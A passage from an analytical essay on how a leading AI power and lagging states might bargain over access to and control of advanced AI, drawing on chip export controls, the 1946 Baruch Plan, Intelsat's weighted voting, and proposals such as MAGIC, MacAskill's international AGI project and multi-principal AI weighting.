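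Even a state that owns and runs its chips needs new ones. If the leader's computing power triples every year, a customer that starts with the same amount and then loses its supply will have a third of the leader's after one year and a ninth after two. The terms of supply can change quickly. In April 2025, Washington began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The H20s already in China kept working, and in July Washington said it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks, though the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had also offended Chinese leaders.

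Domestic compute would also let a laggard return to the race. The leader might therefore compensate it for stopping with the weights of a slightly older model and enough chips to run models but not to train frontier ones. In the earlier example, the state lost 30 if service suddenly ended. If it could switch to an older model of its own and lose only 6, the supplier could no longer extract a privacy law worth 20. The leader would have to be willing to give up control of those weights permanently.

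Using several suppliers also helps. If two suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25%. Two American companies are not independent, because one government can give orders to both. Satellite navigation is already safer in this way, because most new phones can use GPS, Galileo and BeiDou together. The competition also benefited GPS users. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* reports that an American colleague of its author called Galileo "the best investment in GPS", because GPS improved so much afterwards.

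### Amodei's offer to rivals

Dario Amodei proposed using access to AI as a bargaining tool in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Its adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his description of that bargain, in which they would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

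This offer would replace China's lost income, which is the smallest of Beijing's fears, but it would add to the others. The coalition would be militarily superior and committed to promoting a different political system, and China would depend on its rivals for AI with no vote on the terms.

The threat also matters more than the benefits in the worked example. The laggard with a 0.05 chance of winning wanted more than 15 not to attack, so benefits that replaced only its 15 of lost income would not quite be enough, while stronger retaliation would deter it without any payment. Amodei's strategy might therefore succeed against a rival that had already lost, but the rival would still have good reason to race during the years in which its chances fell from 0.3 to 0.05.

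Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes this objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and adds that the entente would almost guarantee a race with China in which both sides neglected safety. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so even the winner would lose. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI out of self-interest and to allow AGI only once its developer can show that people would stay in control. A reader's comment below the essay suggests that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. If Amodei is right to fear permanent authoritarian rule more, a dangerous race could still be the better risk.

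*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* responds to a later Amodei essay and criticizes him for seeing countries as competitors and never mentioning the United Nations. Tegmark's plan has a similar gap for smaller countries. He expects that once Washington and Beijing have their own standards, they will join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" to follow. That might prevent a catastrophe, but smaller states would be under the control of two powers instead of one.

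### What smaller states ask for

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write that Global Majority countries, broadly those outside the rich West, want control over AI to support their own development and their sovereignty as AI economies. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that "sharing" may recreate dependence, and that the United States and China could use it to compete for influence, as they do with foreign aid. They suggest that India use its huge market as leverage to demand both frontier models and the means to develop such models locally.

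Withholding something the leader needs has worked before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers promise the organisation part of their vaccine production in a pandemic. India's bargaining position in AI is less certain. Deccan Herald reports that India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude, with 5.8% of use on Claude's website, but this did not spare the country in June.

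*Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Indian founders drew different conclusions from the cut-off. Pratyush Kumar, whose company Sarvam AI builds Indian models, warned users not to "confuse access with ownership" and wants countries to run and improve AI within their own borders. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, recommends cheaper research and smaller open models, including Chinese ones. He would not ask the government to spend tens of billions of dollars to match the best American models.

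The expense is a much bigger obstacle than it was for Galileo. Experts in the Financial Express article think India would need to invest tens of billions of dollars over several years to close the gap in compute. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Many European companies have decided that independence is not worth a weaker product, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Their governments may judge differently, because a health service can't move to another supplier or country the way a company can.

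Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomatic forum on AI safety, proposes that middle powers pool their money, researchers and compute. He argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that this would give them leverage over the standards that shape their societies, though it would not make them equal competitors. He puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%, a fifteenth of the American share.

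Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, consider an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire frontier systems and distribute them to countries without their own. They see two main problems. The systems may also be useful for weapons, which would limit what the partnership could share, and many recipients lack the infrastructure and training to use them. Vembu's open models avoid the first problem only because their developers have already released them, and India has no say in whether those developers release the next ones.

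## The Baruch Plan: an offer of international control that was refused

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. It offered to put all dangerous nuclear work, including its own, under an international authority. That was far more control than any AI leader has offered its rivals. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

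The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose there. Five consultants did most of the work, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

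The consultants thought that a treaty outlawing the bomb would not be enough, even with inspectors to enforce it. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. States could still operate harmless reactors under licence. This would make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium plant outside the Authority would be a breach, and inspectors would not have to judge what it was for.

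The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on theirs. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the consultants' argument for giving up the American monopoly because it would end anyway. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and thought international control would only speed this up.

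### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, kept the Authority but left more of the industry in private hands. It also added "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for violators.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove this veto only for cases in which a country had broken its promises about atomic energy. He argued there would be no time for long debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

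### What each side would have held at each stage

Baruch left the timetable to a future charter, but he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. The table combines his speech with the consultants' account of the transition.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | All its bombs, plants and secrets, except some theory it discloses | No bomb, but its own programme and secret uranium supplies |
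| The Authority starts work and surveys uranium and thorium | All its bombs and bomb factories; surveyors can visit its mines | No bomb; surveyors on its territory learn what uranium it has |
| The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | Its existing bombs, and staff who know how to build more | No bomb and no national programme; perhaps an Authority plant on its soil |
| Control works fully | No bombs, but the experience of having built them | No bombs and no such experience; no veto over punishment |

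The Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy at the second stage of the plan, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Surveyors crossing Soviet territory could also have identified targets for those bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this order of stages a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

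The consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first job, though the early survey of Soviet resources has been attributed to Baruch. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The State Department published their report, so Soviet officials could also read that sentence, which meant to them that a collapse at any point would leave their country behind.

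American policy had been less rigid only six months earlier. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 also had stages, but the parties could begin one stage before finishing the previous one.

The worked example shows how the order of steps can prevent a deal that both sides want. Racing was worth −65 to the laggard, which had a 0.3 chance of winning and faced a 5% risk of disaster. If a disaster would lower the leader's payoff by the same further 1,000 as the laggard's, racing is worth −5 to the leader. Joint control avoids the disaster and is worth 25 to each, halfway between winning and losing, so both should prefer it.

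Suppose the laggard must open up and halt its programme first, and this cuts its chance of winning a resumed race to 0.05. The leader can then expect 32.5 from walking out and racing, compared with 25 from joint control, while the laggard can expect −102.5. The laggard should foresee this and refuse at the start, even though the final shares are equal. This is another form of the commitment problem, and it arises whenever the laggard's first step would push its chance below 0.1. If the leader gave up something at the same time, so that the laggard's chance stayed near 0.3, neither side would gain by leaving.

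### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and, within six months, pass laws to punish their own offenders. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor the agreement, but the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto, would supervise both.

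Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have lost its bombs within months, while the Soviet Union could have kept its uranium and research hidden. Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) criticized the ban for coming without simultaneous inspection or sanctions. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, gives a further reason for Washington's refusal. American troops were going home from Europe while Soviet troops stayed, so the US government saw the bomb as its protection against a larger army.

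The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn. In August Gromyko was still saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*. The historian David Holloway describes the change in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using papers from Stalin's archive. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he could block them.

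At the end of December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. In 1948 Moscow offered to bring a ban and a control system into force at the same time. That narrowed the dispute over timing, but the two sides still disagreed about what the controllers would be allowed to do.

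### Why the Soviet Union refused

Gromyko gave one reason for the refusal in March 1947. According to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority on the control body. He also objected that the body would interfere in the economic life of states.

His arithmetic was sound. Baruch's speech included no voting rule for the Authority, but if it had the Commission's twelve members and required a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, the Soviet Union and Poland would have needed at least three of the other ten members to block a decision. If each of the ten had an independent 10% chance of joining them, they would have succeeded about 7% of the time. In the earlier example, a reliable veto cut the laggard's loss by 30, so a vote that protects it only 7% of the time would cut the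 loss by about 2.

The loss of the veto explains less of the Soviet refusal than the attention it received would suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto "probably strategically worthless", since the only real way to punish a great power was to threaten war, and a veto would not prevent one. But a vote to punish the Soviet Union would have given such a war United Nations approval. Gromyko also wanted the Security Council to oversee the whole system. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports his complaint that the American text put control "within the framework of the United Nations" instead of the Council. Under Council control, the veto would have covered inspections as well as punishments, and inspections mattered much more in peacetime.

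The evidence is strongest that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made its counter-proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

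But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's wish for a bomb was hard to separate from his doubts about American sincerity, because having his own bomb would protect him if the United States broke its promise. He had grounds for those doubts. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as unwilling to eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

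They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough to produce it. Better voting rules and a fairer order of steps would probably not have persuaded Stalin in 1946. The case is therefore poor evidence that a laggard will refuse every offer of control. It shows how easily a laggard can refuse an offer that gives it a minority vote and asks it to accept inspections while the leader stays armed. Stalin could reject Baruch's terms without revealing whether he would have accepted better ones.

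### MAGIC: one institution with the right to build advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an AI institution with much the same monopoly as the Atomic Development Authority. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and make cloud companies refuse such runs. They would also verify one another's compliance and deny AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

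The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore because of its good relations with both Washington and Beijing. It would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and build more capable ones only after proving that the existing ones were safe. Members would first receive scientific results such as new medicines. If general-purpose systems later proved controllable, members would also share the economic gains.

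A lagging state could repeat Gromyko's objection to a hostile majority, because Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify a voting rule. They say that states that would otherwise be left behind could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but don't explain how. They also want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, and would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. A state outside the inner group would have stopped its own programme in exchange for a share of the benefits and perhaps a vote on work it could not see, which would be closer to a payout than to joint control.

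The order of steps in Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal is better for a laggard than the order in Baruch's. They expect the ban to begin with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development, and to become a treaty later, so the leader would stop first. But stopping AI development is easier to reverse than destroying bombs. American companies would keep their model weights, chips and staff, and the proposal has no timetable for handing any of them to the consortium. Even if both sides stopped on the same day, the one with more chip factories could stockpile chips for a restart.

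Moscow's complaint about economic interference would be weaker against MAGIC at first, since MAGIC would leave specialised systems such as medical imaging alone. The complaint might grow stronger over time, because Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the computing limit as training methods improved, bringing more ordinary work under the ban. Their original limit is already low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computing to train.

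A government that wants AI for its own defence would object most, as Stalin presumably would have. MAGIC would deny it a national programme for as long as the ban lasted and would concentrate the most powerful systems in one place, whereas the consultants of 1946 hoped to balance the Authority's plants between countries. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but dividing AI between countries would give less protection than dividing the nuclear plants, because a seized laboratory could be used sooner. Baruch thought a country would need about a year to make a bomb from a seized plant, but one that seized a laboratory might be running its model within days, if it had the chips.

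A veto would answer some of these objections but revive Baruch's objection, because a member could use it to protect its own secret project. The two sides might avoid this by giving each great power a veto over what the consortium trained and released, while letting no member block the penalties for a confirmed breach of the ban. Baruch's offer removed the veto over penalties without giving the Soviet Union a veto over anything else the Authority did.

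Scher and colleagues come closer to giving China such a veto in their plan for halting superintelligence. The United States and China would be the founding members of the council that governs the agreement, and each would use its own means to verify compliance. If the council's decisions require both votes, each country would have a veto. Scher and colleagues chose these two countries because of their power over AI, and would add other states as necessary. A smaller state would start without a vote and would have to rely on inspections that the United States and China had designed for each other.

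## Intelsat: ownership with weighted votes

When the governments of Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia joined Intelsat in 1964, they accepted a minority vote over communications satellites, which the Soviet Union had refused over atomic energy in 1946. The United States owned most of Intelsat, and an American company ran it. The other members were American allies that could not yet build such a system themselves, so Intelsat is better evidence of what a leader can agree with its allies than with a rival.

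### American control from 1964

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a worldwide satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how Congress then created a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries.

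The United States had the technology and the money to build the satellite system alone, and no ally pressed it to share. But it wanted to win over developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have defeated that purpose. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Left to itself, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a monopoly that served only rich countries.

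European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964.

Each member's votes matched its investment, which depended on how much international telephone traffic it was expected to send by satellite. The United States began with about 61% (Forethought gives 60.1%), the Europeans with about 30%, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5% between them. Members that joined later could receive at most 17% in total, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall only to about 50.6% (0.83 × 61%), still a majority, so nothing could pass without American consent.

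On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed support from other members holding at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held too few, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5 percent at the start, so a united Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

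### What members gained

Members received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. At the end of 1965 Comsat was leasing 66 half-circuits (a half-circuit is one country's half of a telephone link). By 1973 it was leasing 3,146, and the system connected ground stations in 49 countries, according to COMSAT (1973), the company's own magazine. Nicaragua's station opened in November 1972. COMSAT News (1973) reported that when an earthquake struck Managua a month later, the station and amateur radio were the capital's only working links with the outside world.

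The industrial benefits were much less equal, and Europe's share of the work did not match its share of the votes. Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to investment only when a member's companies could match the best price and quality, and American companies had a long head start. By 1972 the United States was supplying 52% of the capital but receiving 92% of Intelsat's spending.

### The permanent agreements of 1973

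The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary and obliged the United States to negotiate a permanent one. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position later. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect on 12 February 1973.

| | From August 1964 | From February 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American ownership | About 61% at first | About 40% at first, then in line with use |
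| American votes | Equal to its ownership, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some after 60 days | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consulting Intelsat |

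Under the 1971 *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, each member's investment had to match its share of the system's use. As other countries used more satellite capacity, they bought more of Intelsat. By 1996 Comsat's share had fallen to 19%, though it was still the largest investor, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office.

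The voting rules, which JAXA's *Article IX* reproduces, also ended the American veto. Suppose the board had 24 governors and the American one held the full 40% of the votes. The others, with 60%, could not reach two-thirds without the United States, but any 21 governors could pass a decision however few votes they held. The United States needed three allies to block such a decision. It could no longer decide anything alone either, since it needed at least three other governors and another 26.7 percentage points of the vote.

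Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Domestic and regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. An earlier U.S. Senate report had argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the advantages of an intergovernmental organisation.

### Symphonie and Europe's own rocket

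Europe's votes in Intelsat gave it no control over the rockets that put satellites into orbit. In 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against helping other countries build communications satellites outside Intelsat's rules. Three years later, France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their two Symphonie satellites. NASA offered to launch them for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. The French and Germans took this to mean that NASA would not launch a working commercial system.

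American officials worried about setting a precedent. A declassified memo in the National Archives warns that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite outside Intelsat, it would have no grounds to refuse a European one.

In October 1970 the United States offered to launch a regional European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. The Europeans understood that blocking the satellite would take a two-thirds vote, so they needed only 26 of the 77 members not to oppose it. In February 1971 the United States changed the condition to a two-thirds vote in favour, which meant Europe needed 52 supporters. Europe had no vote on this change because the United States owned the launchers.

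Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. NASA eventually launched the Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. NASA's contract allowed the satellites to serve experimental and humanitarian purposes but not commercial ones, according to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

By then European governments had agreed, in July 1973, to develop the Ariane rocket, which meant Europe would not have to rely on others for launches. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French and European space agencies, as crediting Symphonie with helping to bring about that decision. The final contract with NASA came too late to have caused the decision, but the preceding years of uncertainty probably contributed. France wanted its own rocket anyway, while Britain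 thought American ones were cheaper. Ariane first flew in 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launches.

A state that joins a shared AI project could have the same problem if another member controls something essential outside the project, such as the supply of chips or electricity. Votes inside the project would not stop that member from withholding that supply.

### Intelsat for AGI

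Forethought thinks Intelsat is a useful model for developing AGI because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses but great strategic importance. The report argues only that Intelsat deserves as much attention as the Manhattan Project or CERN, not that governments should build AGI together. It concedes that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellite communication does. Military users of satellites could run separate systems, whereas the same AI model might help with both medical research and weapons design.

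The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a specific version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He only tentatively considers the project desirable and expects many of the details to be wrong. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's permission to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

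| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% | Countries only |

Half of the 10% would be split equally between countries and half according to population. The draft treaty gives votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that these shares would carry votes. But they might carry none, because the treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

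### Who would decide

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52%. No combination of the other 48% of the votes could change the result.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These cover which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights or pass the intellectual property to a company. The same threshold applies to excluding would-be members, judging whether outsiders are in good standing, enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty.

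If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a decision. The other founders have 15, so the nine founders together have 67% and can pass anything even if the rest of the world votes against it. Even if China bought the entire 23% and all the countries in good standing voted with it, they would have 33%, a third of a point too little to block a decision.

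The American position becomes stronger if some shares carry no votes. If companies buy the whole 23% and the project counts only voting shares, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and can make major decisions alone. The table also shows what happens if the countries in good standing don't vote.

| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | American votes | Other founders' votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
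|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The same problem arises on the first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. If the countries in good standing vote, other countries need to buy just over one point to bring the United States below two-thirds. If those in good standing don't vote, the others need just over 11. Washington could encourage American technology companies to buy the shares first. The companies would get no votes, but China and India could not use those shares to outvote the United States.

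In MacAskill's summary, the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so together, although they might hold well under a tenth of the votes.

But the draft treaty omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It also doesn't specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they do, the American share stays at 52% and the United States always needs allies. If they don't, the United States could end up able to decide alone which model to deploy, which countries to punish and how to rewrite the treaty. Before signing, an ally would want the text to include either the founders' rule or a cap on any one country's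 votes, like the one Intelsat adopted in 1973.

Even with the founders' rule, the list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run or approving one outside the project, so the United States could apparently decide both by simple majority. The members would first have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might limit training, but its contents are left open. "When to deploy a model" might also not cover using an unreleased model inside the project to speed up AI research, which could be the most important decision in an intelligence explosion.

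### What countries outside the project would receive

A country can stay out of the project and remain in good standing if it stops training frontier models and doesn't attack members. It then receives:

- part of the 10% of equity
- cheap but restricted access to models
- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that the members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable.

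Countries that refuse these conditions lose all AI-related trade.

This is a good offer for a country without a frontier programme, which gives up almost nothing, but China would give up a great deal. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its share of the 10% would be roughly 0.9% of the equity. If winning is worth 100, as in the worked example, that share is worth less than 1, and the laggard needed 35 to stop. The promise to respect its sovereignty would matter much more to China, but the members would decide whether to enforce it and whether China was still in good standing.

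China could also join as an ordinary member, which would allow it to buy shares and advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make this more likely, even though Taiwan makes chips that the project would need. Intelsat is a partial precedent. Taiwan's government withdrew in December 1976 and China joined the following August, according to the United Nations Treaty Series, but joining did not require China to stop developing anything.

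### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill thinks the project would have to serve American interests, and be seen to do so. The United States would share the costs, attract researchers who might refuse to work on a purely national project, and secure its supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If buyers took the whole 23% and the countries in good standing paid nothing, the United States would pay about $578 billion of that.

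America's allies also have more leverage than they had in 1964. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips, or to sell them to China, and other governments could close their markets to American AI. MacAskill accepts that many such threats look far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power to whoever builds it. And because the United States would keep most of the control, the threats might not need to be very credible.

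But a country that carried out such a threat by cutting off chip supplies to the United States would hurt its own industry and might lose American military protection. Threats are less believable from allies that depend more on that protection.

### Delay, China and American dominance

A shared project might be too slow to keep its lead. The interim Intelsat agreement took two years after the American law that authorised it, even though there were few negotiators and Europe had little leverage. The permanent agreement took four years. Forethought's 2026 proposal acknowledges that bureaucracy could make decisions incompetent as well as late. Letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone would speed the project up but remove much of the check on American power, which is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting an international project.

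He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes Washington would refuse. He admits that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, and that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. He still prefers a coalition of democracies because he thinks it would be more feasible and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian states.

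From Beijing's point of view, the project could look worse than the current race. Its members would pool money and chips for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill would accept faster AI development in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project pause when it needs to. China would see a larger American-led programme with no guarantee of a pause. MacAskill also tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI", which could persuade Washington but would confirm China's fears.

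The allies would face a version of the commitment problem. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is temporary, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Europe could wait in 1964 because it expected its position to improve, but the United States might be far stronger by the time the AGI talks began. Forethought recognises in its earlier report that the United States would become less willing to give up influence as its dominance grew. MacAskill suggests kill switches and model weights split between the founders, which might stop the United States from seizing the project but would not oblige it to accept a smaller share of the votes. Its allies should therefore negotiate the share they want before AGI exists.

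## One AI system built to serve several parties

In a joint project like Intelsat, a laggard votes on what the AI should value, and the largest member may outvote it. The laggard could instead ask for its values to be built into the system, so that they count in everything the system does. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the general aim "avoiding races by sharing control". They argue that if rivals find it hard to share one system, each has a reason to race for some control over how the technology is first used. A system that incorporated the beliefs and values of several users would weaken that reason. Unlike money, such a system could also address a laggard's fears for its security and way of life.

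### Bargaining over influence

The parties could try to give the system only the values they all share. But that common ground shrinks quickly as more parties join, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), so they would have to negotiate over the rest. The simplest method uses utilities, numbers that express how much each party values an outcome. The system multiplies each party's utility by an agreed weight, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. (These weights are priorities, and have nothing to do with model weights.)

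Influence of this kind can replace a payout. In the worked example, a race was worth −15 to the laggard and 45 to the leader. Suppose a shared system's value to each party rises linearly with that party's weight, from −50 (the same as losing) at zero to 100 (the same as winning) at full weight, and ignore the cost of building it. The laggard then prefers sharing to racing if its weight is above 23%, and the leader does if the laggard's weight is below 37%. The midpoint of that range, 30%, is also the laggard's chance of winning the race. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that if two developers could agree on who would probably win, they might merge their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

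### Why the weights should move

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports fixed weights, but only for parties with the same beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what changes when their beliefs differ. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs before the system starts.

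In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27.

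The general rule is that, at each step, the system should choose the action with the highest value of

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, and *P* is the probability, under the party's original beliefs, of everything the system has since observed. *E* is the utility the party would expect from the action, given its own beliefs and the new observations. A party whose predictions are right has a higher *P*, so its goals count for more. Both parties accept this in advance because each gains influence in the futures it thinks likely and gives it up in those it thinks unlikely.

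Suppose a leader and a laggard start with equal weights. The leader gives an event a probability of 0.8, and the laggard gives it 0.4.

| | Leader's weight | Laggard's weight |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| If the event happens | 67% | 33% |
| If it does not happen | 25% | 75% |
| Average that each party expects, on its own beliefs | 58% | 58% |

If the event happens, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or two to one. Yet both parties were right to expect more than half of the influence, given their own beliefs.

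### What the laggard may be left with

A laggard that bargained for equal influence could soon have very little. If five such events happened in a row, and both parties had treated them as independent, the weights would be 32 to 1, leaving the laggard with 3%. Beforehand, the laggard would have put the chance of all five happening at 1%, while the leader would have put it at 33%.

A party with a third of the weight can also get much less than a third of the benefits. With weights of two to one, the cake robot is indifferent between splitting the next cake and giving all of it to the leader, so the laggard would get nothing after losing one more bet.

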